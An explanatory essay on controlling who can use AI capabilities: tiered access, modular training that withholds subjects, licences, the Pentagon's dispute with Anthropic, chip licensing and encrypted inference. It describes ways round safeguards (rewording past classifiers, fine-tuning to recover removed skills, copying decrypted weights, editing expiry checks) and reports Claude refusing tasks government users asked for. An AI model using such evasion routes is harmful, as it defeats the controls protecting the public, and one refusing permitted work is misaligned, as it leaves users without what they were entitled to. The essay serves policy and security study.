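Even a perfect classifier would not remove the risk that people with permission will misuse the system. An identity check can confirm who a security tester is and that her employer does security work, but not what she will do next month. She could ask for a program that exploits a flaw in a client's server and then use it against somebody else's server, and her request would look the same as a legitimate one. The programme forbids any request "with stated malicious intent", a rule that competent criminals can avoid by not stating their intent.

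The tiers reduce the number of people who can do this. They also make it easier to trace, because Anthropic knows who the customers are and by default keeps their prompts and answers for monitoring. Those measures deter people who fear being caught, but they do not limit what a determined user can obtain before anybody looks at the records.

Somebody else may also be using the account. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that only selected companies would have access to Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of these models. A handful of people in a private online forum got access the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). One of them worked for an outside contractor of Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported. The group combined that person's access with leaked information about the company's habits to guess where the model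 was. They reportedly did not use it for cyberattacks, but the access rules would not have stopped them from trying.

Anthropic's current rules protect better against stolen credentials than against shared access. Defense Access allows only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will allow no fixed keys. Under the seven-day rule, a thief can use a copied key for at most a week. But an employee who logs in properly can keep letting a friend type until somebody notices.

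### Answers that travel

A user with permission can also pass the model's answers on to others. A file containing a working attack program works equally well for someone who could never have passed the identity check. Anthropic therefore requires separate approval for companies that use the programme to serve customers. It accepts one arrangement in which the company's own staff operate Claude, review the work, and give the customer only the finished result. Companies cannot yet get approval for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. These rules put a person between the model and the customer, but once the file is on the company's computers, only the company's contract with Anthropic governs where it goes.

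In distillation, a rival developer copies a model's capabilities by sending it a large number of prompts and training its own model to produce similar answers. Because the rival holds the new model's weights, Anthropic's tiers don't apply to that model. In June, Anthropic added classifiers to detect distillation, and requests they flag go to a weaker model. But each prompt may be an ordinary question about programming. The number and pattern of the prompts are more revealing, although the rival can obscure them by spreading the prompts over many accounts.

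The tiers still affect what a rival can copy. A rival with only Fable accounts cannot collect the cybersecurity answers that the classifiers withhold. But it can collect good answers about ordinary programming, and a model that gets better at programming will probably also get somewhat better at finding flaws in programs.

Restrictions inside the weights address the weakness of the classifier, because a cleverly worded prompt cannot reach a capability if the part of the model that holds it is left out of the calculation. They would not solve any of the problems just described, which all begin with somebody who can get the answers from the developer's server.

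### Training a model with detachable parts

A developer could train a separate model for each group of customers, for example leaving virology papers out of one and texts on hacking out of another. Each model would need its own training run, which is far too expensive for the largest models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) that gets nearly the same result from a single run.

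A language model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer contains a large block of weights known as an MLP. GRAM keeps this block as the core and puts several small blocks, the modules, beside it, one for each sensitive subject. If *h* is the list of numbers that enters the block, the result is

*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*)

Here *E*₁ is the calculation in the core and *E*₂ to *E*ₙ are the calculations in the modules. Each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

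To make each module learn its own subject, the developer labels the training documents and lets the label decide which weights change:

1. For a batch of general text, the training program updates the core. In a fifth of these batches in the main experiment, it also switches on and updates one module at random, so that the core learns to work well with or without modules.
2. For a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module make the predictions together. The program always updates the module, but it updates the core only half the time.
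3. The other modules stay off during the virology batch and learn nothing from it.

The fraction used in the second step, one half, is a compromise. If virology papers changed the core more often, the model would be better at virology with the module on, but it would also retain more virology knowledge after the developer switched the module off.

When a customer without permission for virology sends a prompt, the server sets *m* for the virology module to 0. This gate only checks the permissions on the customer's account, so it does not have to judge the prompt. The gate restricts the model as well as the customer. An agent running without the cybersecurity module cannot use that module on its own initiative, whereas an agent behind a classifier still has the full capability and might find wording that the classifier misses.

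### Measuring what is missing

Roland and colleagues measure each model's loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts text it has not seen. Small improvements in loss become more and more expensive as training continues, so they translate the loss into an amount of training. They first train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the text and record its loss on each subject along the way. Let *T*(ℓ) be the number of steps the baseline took to reach loss ℓ on a subject. For another model on the same subject,

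compute ratio = *T*(loss of the other model) / *T*(final loss of the baseline)

Suppose the baseline trained for 100,000 steps. If GRAM with its virology module off predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after 60,000 steps, its compute ratio for virology is 0.6. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for every permitted subject and 0 for every withheld one. Zero is unrealistic because much of predicting a virology paper is predicting English, which the core must be able to do. For the same reason, a ratio of 0.6 does not mean that 60% of the model's knowledge about viruses remains.

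The first experiment used children's stories sorted by topic and a model of only 26 million weights. With its module for alien-encounter stories switched on, GRAM scored 0.99 on that topic, the same as a model trained on those stories. On stories about deadlines, a topic both models were supposed to lack, GRAM scored 0.61 and the separately trained model scored 0.65.

The more realistic experiment used models with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens (pieces of text about the size of a word) of general material and 160 million tokens about four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. One of the five profiles had general knowledge only, and the other four each added one subject. GRAM's results were close to those of five separately trained models on both the permitted and the withheld subjects,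 with a fifth of the training. Its modules added at most 10% to the weights active in the MLP blocks.

The saving is fivefold because there were five profiles. Four modules can be on or off in 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and without GRAM a developer who wanted all of them would need 16 training runs. GRAM did as well at virology with all four modules on as with only the virology module on, though it had never trained with all four on at once. Low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that a developer trains after the main model, did about as well as GRAM when used one at a time but interfered with one another when several were on.

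GRAM also handled missing labels better. When half the training text had no label, its average ratio on withheld subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both separately trained models and adapters. Those two methods treat an unlabelled virology paper as general text and train the core on it. GRAM turns on all its modules for unlabelled text, and Roland and colleagues think a module that already specialises in virology absorbs most of the paper's content. This advantage may matter more in practice than the saving, because nobody can label the training text of a large model without mistakes.

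They repeated the comparison for seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Larger models learned less about withheld subjects relative to the baseline, and their performance on permitted subjects suffered little. This may be because small models learn mostly general language from any text, while large ones also learn facts that appear only in specialist papers. The trend is encouraging, but the two largest sizes had only one run each, and GRAM's virology score at 5 billion weights was anomalous. Mistral's Large 4 has about a trillion weights, 200 times as many as the largest model in the experiment.

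### Trying to recover the capability

A high loss with the module off could mean that the model's knowledge of a subject was suppressed rather than removed. To check, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 512 passages, about half a million tokens, from each subject it was supposed to lack, and kept the version with the lowest loss. A model that had gone through unlearning regained most of what it had lost. GRAM with its modules off resisted relearning about as well as a model that had never been trained on the subject.

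Resistance also seemed to grow with model size, but the test grew weaker too, because it used the same half a million tokens while the training data increased. The 800-million model had 20 tokens of general text per weight, plus 1% for the four subjects together. At those proportions, half a million tokens is about a fifth of the virology text for a model with 50 million weights, but only 0.2% for one with 5 billion. Roland and colleagues say that the test represents an attacker with limited means. They expect an attacker with much more data or computing power to recover part of the capability, even from a model whose developer had filtered its training text.

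An attacker with all the weights could restore the capability without fine-tuning, by switching the module back on. To prevent this, a developer would have to delete the module from any copy it gave away.

Some subjects, such as vaccine research and the misuse of viruses, may also overlap too much for any training method to separate. Loss on research papers is an indirect measure of danger, and the experiment did not test whether a model without its virology module could still help someone plan a laboratory procedure.

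### Dials in a finished model

GRAM has to be part of the original training run, so it can't be applied to existing models. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) instead adapt a finished model so that the developer can turn parts of it down for particular users. They used Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion weights, and the whole procedure took about 45 hours on single graphics processors.

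The method replaces each of 84 large tables of weights with the product of two smaller tables, whose components have a fixed order. A dial for each large table sets how many components the model uses, always starting from the first, so a lower setting uses only components that a higher setting also uses. Further training makes the model usable at lower settings. With ten settings on each of 84 dials, there are 10⁸⁴ configurations, so a program searches for one that lowers the score on a forbidden subject without doing much harm elsewhere. The chosen configuration is the user's profile.

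One profile is below another if none of its dials is set higher. Under this ordering, the profiles form a lattice, which means that any two have a meet, the highest profile below both, and a join, the lowest profile above both. The meet has the lower of the two settings on each dial, and the join has the higher.

Suppose a developer serves Ana, who tests a bank's network, and Ben, who develops vaccines. Ana may not use virology, and Ben may not use cybersecurity. Imagine a model with just two dials, each numbered from 0 to 10 and each affecting mainly one subject:

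| Who is asking | Virology dial | Cybersecurity dial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 2 | 10 |
| Ben | 10 | 2 |
| Ana, if both restrictions apply to her (the meet) | 2 | 2 |
| Ana and Ben, if they share answers (the join) | 10 | 10 |

If Ana moves to a job that requires neither subject, the developer gives her the meet, which includes neither. If she and Ben share answers while each has access to one subject, they have both subjects between them, although neither has broken a rule about their own account. Anthropic's plans in June would have allowed such a pair, because the programme for biologists lifted only the biology safeguards and the one for network defenders lifted only the cybersecurity safeguards.

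Sharing is more worrying when the developer has barred both users from the same subject. In the real model, no dial controls only one subject, so the search might restrict virology for Ana by lowering one dial and for Ben by lowering another. The join would then have both dials at 10 and restrict nothing. In the experiment, three of the four joins were identical to the unrestricted model for this reason. Vanagas and colleagues therefore require the developer to test the join on every subject that all members of a group are barred from.

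The proof behind this rule is that Ana can pass any question to Ben and use his answer, so together they do at least as well as whichever of them does better. The proof does not show that two people sharing answers can do everything the join could do. The join is a cautious substitute for what a group can actually do, which would be hard to measure directly.

### Results on unseen questions

Vanagas and colleagues measured the profiles with four-option multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so guessing would score 25%. They split the questions in half before measuring anything. The search could use only one half, and they read the results on the other half once, at the end.

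| Profile meant to restrict | Drop on the half used for the search (points) | Drop on the unseen half (points) | Unrestricted model's lead over guessing on the unseen half (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 7.5 | 3.8 | 40.1 |
| Chemistry | 16.0 | 5.3 | 22.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.4 | −1.0 | 16.6 |

On questions not used in the search, the biology profile's effect halved, the chemistry profile's effect fell by two thirds, and the cybersecurity profile made the model slightly better at the subject it was supposed to restrict. A search that compares many configurations on the same questions will favour some that did well on them by luck. Researchers who report results only for the questions they searched on would miss this.

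Even the effects that survived are small. A user barred from biology by the developer would lose less than a tenth of the model's advantage over random guessing. The lattice clearly describes how restrictions combine, but these profiles are much too weak to enforce a restriction.

The theory of combined restrictions also assumes that turning dials down never makes the model better at a forbidden subject. If that is true, the meet of two profiles is at least as restrictive as either. Vanagas and colleagues found the assumption false for individual dials. In 383 of 2,016 measurements, the score was higher after they turned a dial down, by as much as 4.3 points. The theorem needs the assumption only when comparing a meet with the profiles that form it, and in those comparisons it nearly held. On unseen questions, no meet weakened a restriction by more than 2.4 points, and none of these increases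 in score was statistically significant. The meet of the biology and chemistry profiles lowered the biology score by 6.8 points and the chemistry score by 6.9, more than either profile did alone.

Combining restrictions can severely harm abilities they weren't meant to limit, even when each restriction alone does no visible harm. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly when it scores the right option above the others, and that the right option leads by 10 on every history question. Two profiles each reduce that lead by 6. Under either profile alone, the lead is 4 and the model still gets every question right, but under both, the lead is 10 − 12 = −2 and it gets every question wrong. The loss of accuracy under each profile separately therefore can't guarantee a useful limit on the loss under both.

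This happened to a lesser degree in practice. At the meet of the biology and chemistry profiles, the model missed 3 of 92 questions on related college subjects that it had answered correctly under each profile separately. In a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, no single profile changed the score on unrelated subjects such as philosophy and history by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1 points. A developer who sells combinations of restrictions has to test every combination, and ten restrictions can form 1,023 of them.

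### Queries only

Vanagas and colleagues state that both methods protect the developer's server only while users can do nothing but send prompts and read answers. The server must know who is asking, and users must not be able to change their own profile or the weights. The withheld components are still on the server, and the method does not withstand fine-tuning. A developer that let customers fine-tune the model would break the condition, even if the weights never left its servers. The guarantees cover average performance on a chosen set of questions, so a persistent user might do better by adapting each prompt to the last answer.

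None of these methods gives the model different values. In June, Anthropic expected the alignment of its first pair, Fable and Mythos, to be similar because they shared an underlying model. The approved security tester therefore gets a model with the same aims and more ways to act on them, so its alignment matters more in her tier than in the public one. With GRAM, a badly aligned model would lose the use of a module but keep its aims and everything else it knew. Developers do much of their alignment training after the stage in which GRAM separates the subjects, and Roland and colleagues do not yet know whether that later training would reinforce or erode the separation.

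## Legal terms, government permits and chip licences

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can turn off a capability for one customer at any time. If the customer has a copy of the weights, the developer needs another way to control how the customer uses the model, and people use the word "licence" for several very different ways of doing this.

| Licence | Who issues it | What it puts conditions on | How a breach comes to light | What happens then |
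| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terms of use | The developer | The purposes of use | Somebody complains, or the user admits it | The user loses the right to use the model, and the developer may sue |
| Government permit | A state | Building, releasing or exporting | Inspections and compulsory reports | Fines, or an order to withdraw the product |
| Expiring copy | The developer | How long the model runs | A program on the customer's machine checks | The program stops |
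| Chip licence | A chip maker or a state | The amount of computing | A meter in the chip counts | The chip slows down or stops |

### Terms of use

Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developers published its weights in 2022, came with an OpenRAIL licence. These licences let anyone download, change and share a model but forbid listed uses. Stable Diffusion's list includes spreading false information to harm people and giving medical advice. Anyone who passes on the model, even in modified form, must impose the same bans on the next user.

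The bans therefore formally apply to every copy. But a downloaded model sends nothing back to its developer, who learns of a breach only if somebody reports it. The licence also allows the developer to restrict forbidden uses remotely, although the published files contain no means of doing so.

A developer who learns of a licence breach still has to identify the user and persuade a court in the right country. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects a model's weights at all, since a training program, not a person, produced them. If copyright does not protect them, the licence is only a contract, and someone who got the weights from a friend may never have agreed to it.

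Chip makers also have trouble enforcing their terms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions customers who bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming chips and connected them to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms. The terms mainly restrain customers who fear a lawsuit or want to keep buying from Nvidia.

### Terms against the Pentagon

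A supplier's lawsuit posed little threat to the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security work. Anthropic's terms for this work permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations. They excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could identify and strike a target by itself.

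Both exclusions were purely contractual, as Judge Rita Lin found in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical way to enforce the policy. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not read the scores.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do with data about Americans. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he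 would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke a law that compels companies to supply what national security requires. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a risk under two separate laws, which shut it out of Pentagon systems as a direct supplier and subcontractor.

The government's reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had also been negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In court, Anthropic gave evidence that it could not, and the government offered no rebuttal. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. Changing the model requires training a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before using. The government then shifted to the narrower argument that Anthropic might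 deliver a "poisoned" new version.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin read it as directed at covert acts, not at a supplier who openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Officials did not act as if they feared sabotage either. The day after the designation, Michael e-mailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

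The appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had looked at one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

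The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had no remote off switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour in each new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using systems "trapped in amber." On this reasoning, a supplier's ordinary power to train its own model was enough to make the supplier a security risk.

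Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the verbs around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant subversive acts carried out by deception. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, highlights her warning that, on the majority's reading, any contractor that can and will enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable is a risk by definition.

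The majority is right that a supplier can change a model through training in ways the customer's tests may miss, because nobody can yet inspect a trillion weights. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But every supplier of AI models can make such changes, including those the Pentagon chose instead. Customers can also plan around restrictions more easily when the supplier announces them.

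The government has a better argument about authority. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in the appeal, argues that a company embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations." That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so. The argument less clearly justifies barring contractors from using Claude in Pentagon systems. The majority accepted that checking each contractor's use separately would have caused delay, expense and uncertainty.

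The two rulings can both stand, because the appeals judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The designation under the 2018 law is still in force. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

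Whatever the courts decide, the terms restrained the Pentagon only while it wanted Claude enough to accept them. They included no mechanism to prevent an autonomous strike, and other suppliers were willing to sell without such terms.

### Permission from the state

Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* (2023), published before he joined Microsoft, proposes that governments license the developers of the most powerful AI systems. It compares releasing such a system to launching a rocket, which already requires official approval in the United States. Developers would have to meet binding safety standards to keep their licences.

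China comes closest to requiring a government licence for AI products offered to the public. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before releasing a chatbot that could influence public opinion, which in practice covers most chatbots. The rule exempts models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public, so companies need a permit to release a model publicly but not to build one.

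Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission and assess the model's risks, but does not need prior approval. The Commission can later fine the developer or order it to withdraw the model. The United States required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but in January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that created this requirement. That September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar developers from releasing advanced models unless they take part in a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least a million dollars a day.

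The US government decides case by case whether to license Nvidia's sales of H200 processors to China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). These decisions affect what Chinese developers can build, although no American official examines their models.

A state can enforce permits on developers more easily than a developer can enforce terms on millions of users. O'Gara and colleagues point out that only a handful of organisations train the most advanced models, typically on more than 100,000 top chips each. Data centres that large are hard to hide, and inspectors can visit them. But once a licensed developer has published a model's weights, revoking the permit does not remove the copies other people hold.

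The same paper predicts that governments will pursue safety better than companies do, because commercial competition does not drive them. The Pentagon dispute is a counterexample, because the company wanted the restriction and the government wanted it removed. A permit system reflects the priorities of whoever runs it, and a government that licenses private developers may exempt its own military.

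### Copies that expire

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) looks for a way to let people use a model without giving them the means to misuse it. A model's file is both information that people can copy and inspect and a tool that they can run. Structured access lets people use the tool but withholds the information they would need to rebuild it.

Limiting how an AI model is used takes two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. For example, a developer might remove medical texts from the training data or refuse customers who want diagnoses. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting round those limits by retraining the model or building another without them.

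Shevlane argues against trying to allow only good uses of a system by publishing some of the information about it and keeping the rest. Microsoft researchers once released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the final code needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. People who found substitutes for the missing code online had the whole chatbot, while everyone else had nothing usable. No partial release would have enabled only the good uses. A developer also cannot take information back after learning that it was dangerous, or stop its recipients from passing it on.

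A local copy of a model needs controls built into its software and protection against tampering, such as scrambling the model to make it hard to alter. Shevlane considers this possible but clearly worse than keeping the model on the developer's servers.

For example, suppose the invoice company wants a model on its own server, and the developer agrees to a one-year trial. The developer encrypts the weights and supplies a program that decrypts them only if it has a valid permission for the current month. If the company stops paying, the developer stops sending permissions and the model no longer starts. This works against a company that has merely forgotten to renew, but a determined administrator can set the server's clock back or edit the program to skip the check. While the model is running, the administrator may also be able to copy the decrypted weights out of memory and use them after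 the trial ends.

In the Pentagon case, Anthropic could credibly say that it had no way to shut down an installed Claude model. If the Pentagon's copy had needed monthly renewal, the company would have had a way to enforce its two exclusions, and Michael's fear of losing the model during an operation would have been well founded.

### A chip that needs renewing

The administrator could edit the check because it was ordinary software. Shevlane mentions a similar difficulty with machines that print DNA. A laboratory that prints DNA to order can screen every order, but the machines are spreading to other buyers, so some researchers want manufacturers to build locks into the hardware. A similar proposal for AI is to make chips that do little or no work without a licence. O'Gara and colleagues call this offline licensing and see it as an option for governments if the risks of AI come to justify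 it.

Such a chip needs a meter that counts its work, a way to check licences, and a throttle that slows or stops it. The licence relies on a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but that anybody with the matching public key can check. The maker builds the issuer's public key into the chip. A renewal could then go as follows:

1. The chip generates a fresh random number *n*, stores it, and outputs it together with its own serial number *d*.
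2. The owner sends *d* and *n* to the issuer, over the internet or on a memory stick.
3. If the issuer agrees, it writes a licence *L* = (*d*, *n*, *B*, *t*), where *B* is the number of operations allowed and *t* is the expiry date. It signs *L* with its secret key.
4. The owner loads the licence and the signature into the chip. The chip checks the signature and compares *d* and *n* with its own numbers.
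5. If everything matches, the chip sets its remaining allowance to *B* and deletes *n*.
6. The meter subtracts each operation from the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero or the date passes *t*, the throttle acts.

The signature stops the owner from writing their own licence, and the serial number stops one licence from working on more than one chip. The random number prevents the owner from reusing January's licence in February, because by then the chip requires a different *n*.

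Each of the two limits in the licence also makes up for a weakness in the other. Enforcing the date requires a clock that keeps running when the owner cuts the power, which is hard to guarantee, whereas enforcing the count requires only a memory that the owner cannot reset. But with a count alone, an owner could leave chips idle for months and save up the allowances for one large job.

With a remote off switch, the issuer only has to signal the chips it wants to stop, but an owner can block the signal by unplugging the network cable, and the chip keeps working. A licensed chip needs renewals, so if its owner disconnects it, it stops when its current licence runs out. This design follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing access unless a rule grants it.

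The issuer pays for this with a delay. Suppose it licenses 1,000 chips for 30 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the next day learns that the owner is a smuggler. It can refuse the next renewal, but in the worst case the owner still gets nearly the whole allowance:

1,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 86,400 seconds × 30 days ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations

A seven-day licence would reduce this to about 6 × 10²³. But if the issuer's office had to close for ten days, every honest customer's chips would stop too.

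### How much computing, not what for

An allowance of 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations is less than 3% of the 10²⁶ at which American developers once had to report a training run. A licence of this size would therefore keep the smuggler from training one of the largest models that month, but it would do little to limit somebody who already has one. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active weight for each piece of text. Even with a trillion active weights, the allowance would cover about 1.3 trillion pieces of text, and a program that attacks a computer network might need only a few thousand.

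The meter counts multiplications, which are the same whether the model is checking invoices or forging them. An issuer can ask what the chips are for and refuse a licence if the purpose is unacceptable, but the chip cannot check whether the owner told the truth. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss limiting how many chips an owner can link at high speed. This limit comes slightly closer to controlling purpose, since training the largest models requires very many linked chips. A finished model can run on a small group, however, so the limit does not prevent its misuse.

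The scheme has other drawbacks. Whoever holds the issuer's secret key can stop every chip that depends on it, and a thief with the key could license them all. Customers would have to reveal something about their work, and skilled attackers, possibly including states, would try to tamper with the chips physically. But the rule could be narrow. High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so requiring a licence for them would leave phones, cars and almost all other electronics unaffected.

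### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers are closer to requiring proof of where chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to comply with the draft: building inspections, company statements, or location signals from the chips.

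Timing a chip's reply to a message is one way to check its location remotely. A trusted computer sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes *t* seconds, the distance is at most *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer as long as the signing key stays inside the chip. Even a perfect location test would not show who is using the chip, because a customer in China can rent a processor in Malaysia and use it remotely.

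Nvidia has not publicly confirmed that it could meet the requirements. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said company representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked about this account. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

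Nvidia has opposed remote shutdown more openly. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch in a chip would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had them. Foreign buyers thus have the same worry about American chips that the Pentagon had about Claude, and that worry would be justified for a chip that needs an American licence.

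Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last needed, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the annual defence bill, as Faisal reported. By 9 December the House's final version included all three, and Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). One of the others, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban chip makers for at least 18 months from selling to China chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200.

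## When the operator owns the machine

An export ban keeps chips away from a buyer. Terms of use, expiring copies and chip licences instead leave the hardware with the very person they restrict. The invoice company's administrator, who could copy decrypted weights out of memory during a trial, is one example of a general argument against restricting an operator:

1. To run a model, a machine has to calculate with the model's weights.
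2. The operator can inspect and change everything in the machine.
3. Anyone who can inspect the software can tell the model apart from the checks around it.
4. So the operator can copy the weights and run them without the checks.

Encrypting the weights on disk does not refute step 1, because ordinary software has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. Step 3 is usually easy for language models because the weights are ordinary files and a date check or classifier is separate code. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) calls it "trivial" for a customer to extract the weights of a model shipped in the usual way, and the developer would not notice.

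Film publishers have the same problem. A DVD holds an encrypted film, but every player must contain a key to show it. In 1999 programmers took a key out of a software player and published a program that unlocked the discs. One success was enough, because other people could then copy films without breaking the encryption themselves. Game publishers do a little better because much of a game's income arrives in the first weeks, so copy protection that lasts a month or two can pay for itself. Games that keep an essential part on the publisher's servers are even harder to copy, for the same reason that a rented model is.

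A film's viewer has to receive the film itself, at least as pictures and sound, but a model's user needs only its answers. A machine could therefore conceivably let its operator use a model but not copy it. Cryptographers have tried to keep the weights encrypted during the calculation, which would defeat step 1, and to scramble programs so that no one can understand them, which would defeat step 3. Chip makers have tried to defeat step 2 by locking the machine's owner out of part of it.

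### Customers, thieves, states and developers

The lock needs to be stronger against some operators than others. A company that has licensed a model could be sued for breaking the lock, so it probably won't try if that would cost more than the licence fee. A thief who copies the model's files from the developer's network has no contract to lose, and avoids the classifiers and account checks that run on the developer's servers. A state can pay a laboratory to take chips apart, order a data centre's staff to cooperate, or seize the building.

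Security specialists take theft by states seriously. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what would do most for AI security. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first. Hardware that protects weights while a model runs ranked fourth, and a tamper-proof module for storing them ranked eighth. The paper discloses that some of its contributors work for a firm that sells security assessments to AI developers, but neither hardware project is that firm's main business.

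The developer is also an operator, and none of these locks restricts it. It has the weights in usable form because it trained the model, and it issues the keys that everyone else needs. Encryption can stop a customer from removing a safeguard, but the developer can still remove that safeguard on its own servers. A lock could restrict the developer only if someone else held some of the keys from the beginning.

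### Calculating with encrypted numbers

A person can calculate with numbers they cannot read. Suppose the invoice company wants a stranger to add two bills, of 4,000 and 300 euros, without learning either amount. It adds a secret number to each, say 71,512 and 20,944, and sends the stranger the results, 75,512 and 21,244. The stranger returns their sum, 96,756. The company subtracts its two secret numbers and gets 4,300.

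Fully homomorphic encryption extends this idea to multiplication, with a single key for all the numbers. Additions and multiplications can approximate everything a language model calculates, though long polynomials have to replace steps such as division. Each multiplication also reduces how many more an encrypted number can go through, and a slow procedure called bootstrapping has to restore that capacity.

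In September 2026 Fan, Chen and colleagues presented Themis, an open-source system that ran Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. This took 366 seconds on one Nvidia H100, a high-end AI processor. Two months later *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time for a prompt of the same length to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. These times cover only reading the prompt, before the model writes a long answer. Without encryption, the same work takes about 2 × 10¹² operations, which an H100 can do in roughly a hundredth of a second. On one H100, TurboFHE is therefore about 10,000 times slower than running the model unencrypted.

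Progress of this kind may eventually make encrypted prompts practical, but containment requires protecting the weights from the server's operator. These systems instead protect the user's prompt from the server, which holds the weights unencrypted. Fan and colleagues state that they do not protect the weights at all.

A developer could reverse the roles by encrypting the weights and keeping the key, so that the operator's machine never held usable weights. But the answers would also be encrypted, and the operator would have to send each one to the developer for decryption. The developer could avoid most of the computing by running the model itself instead.

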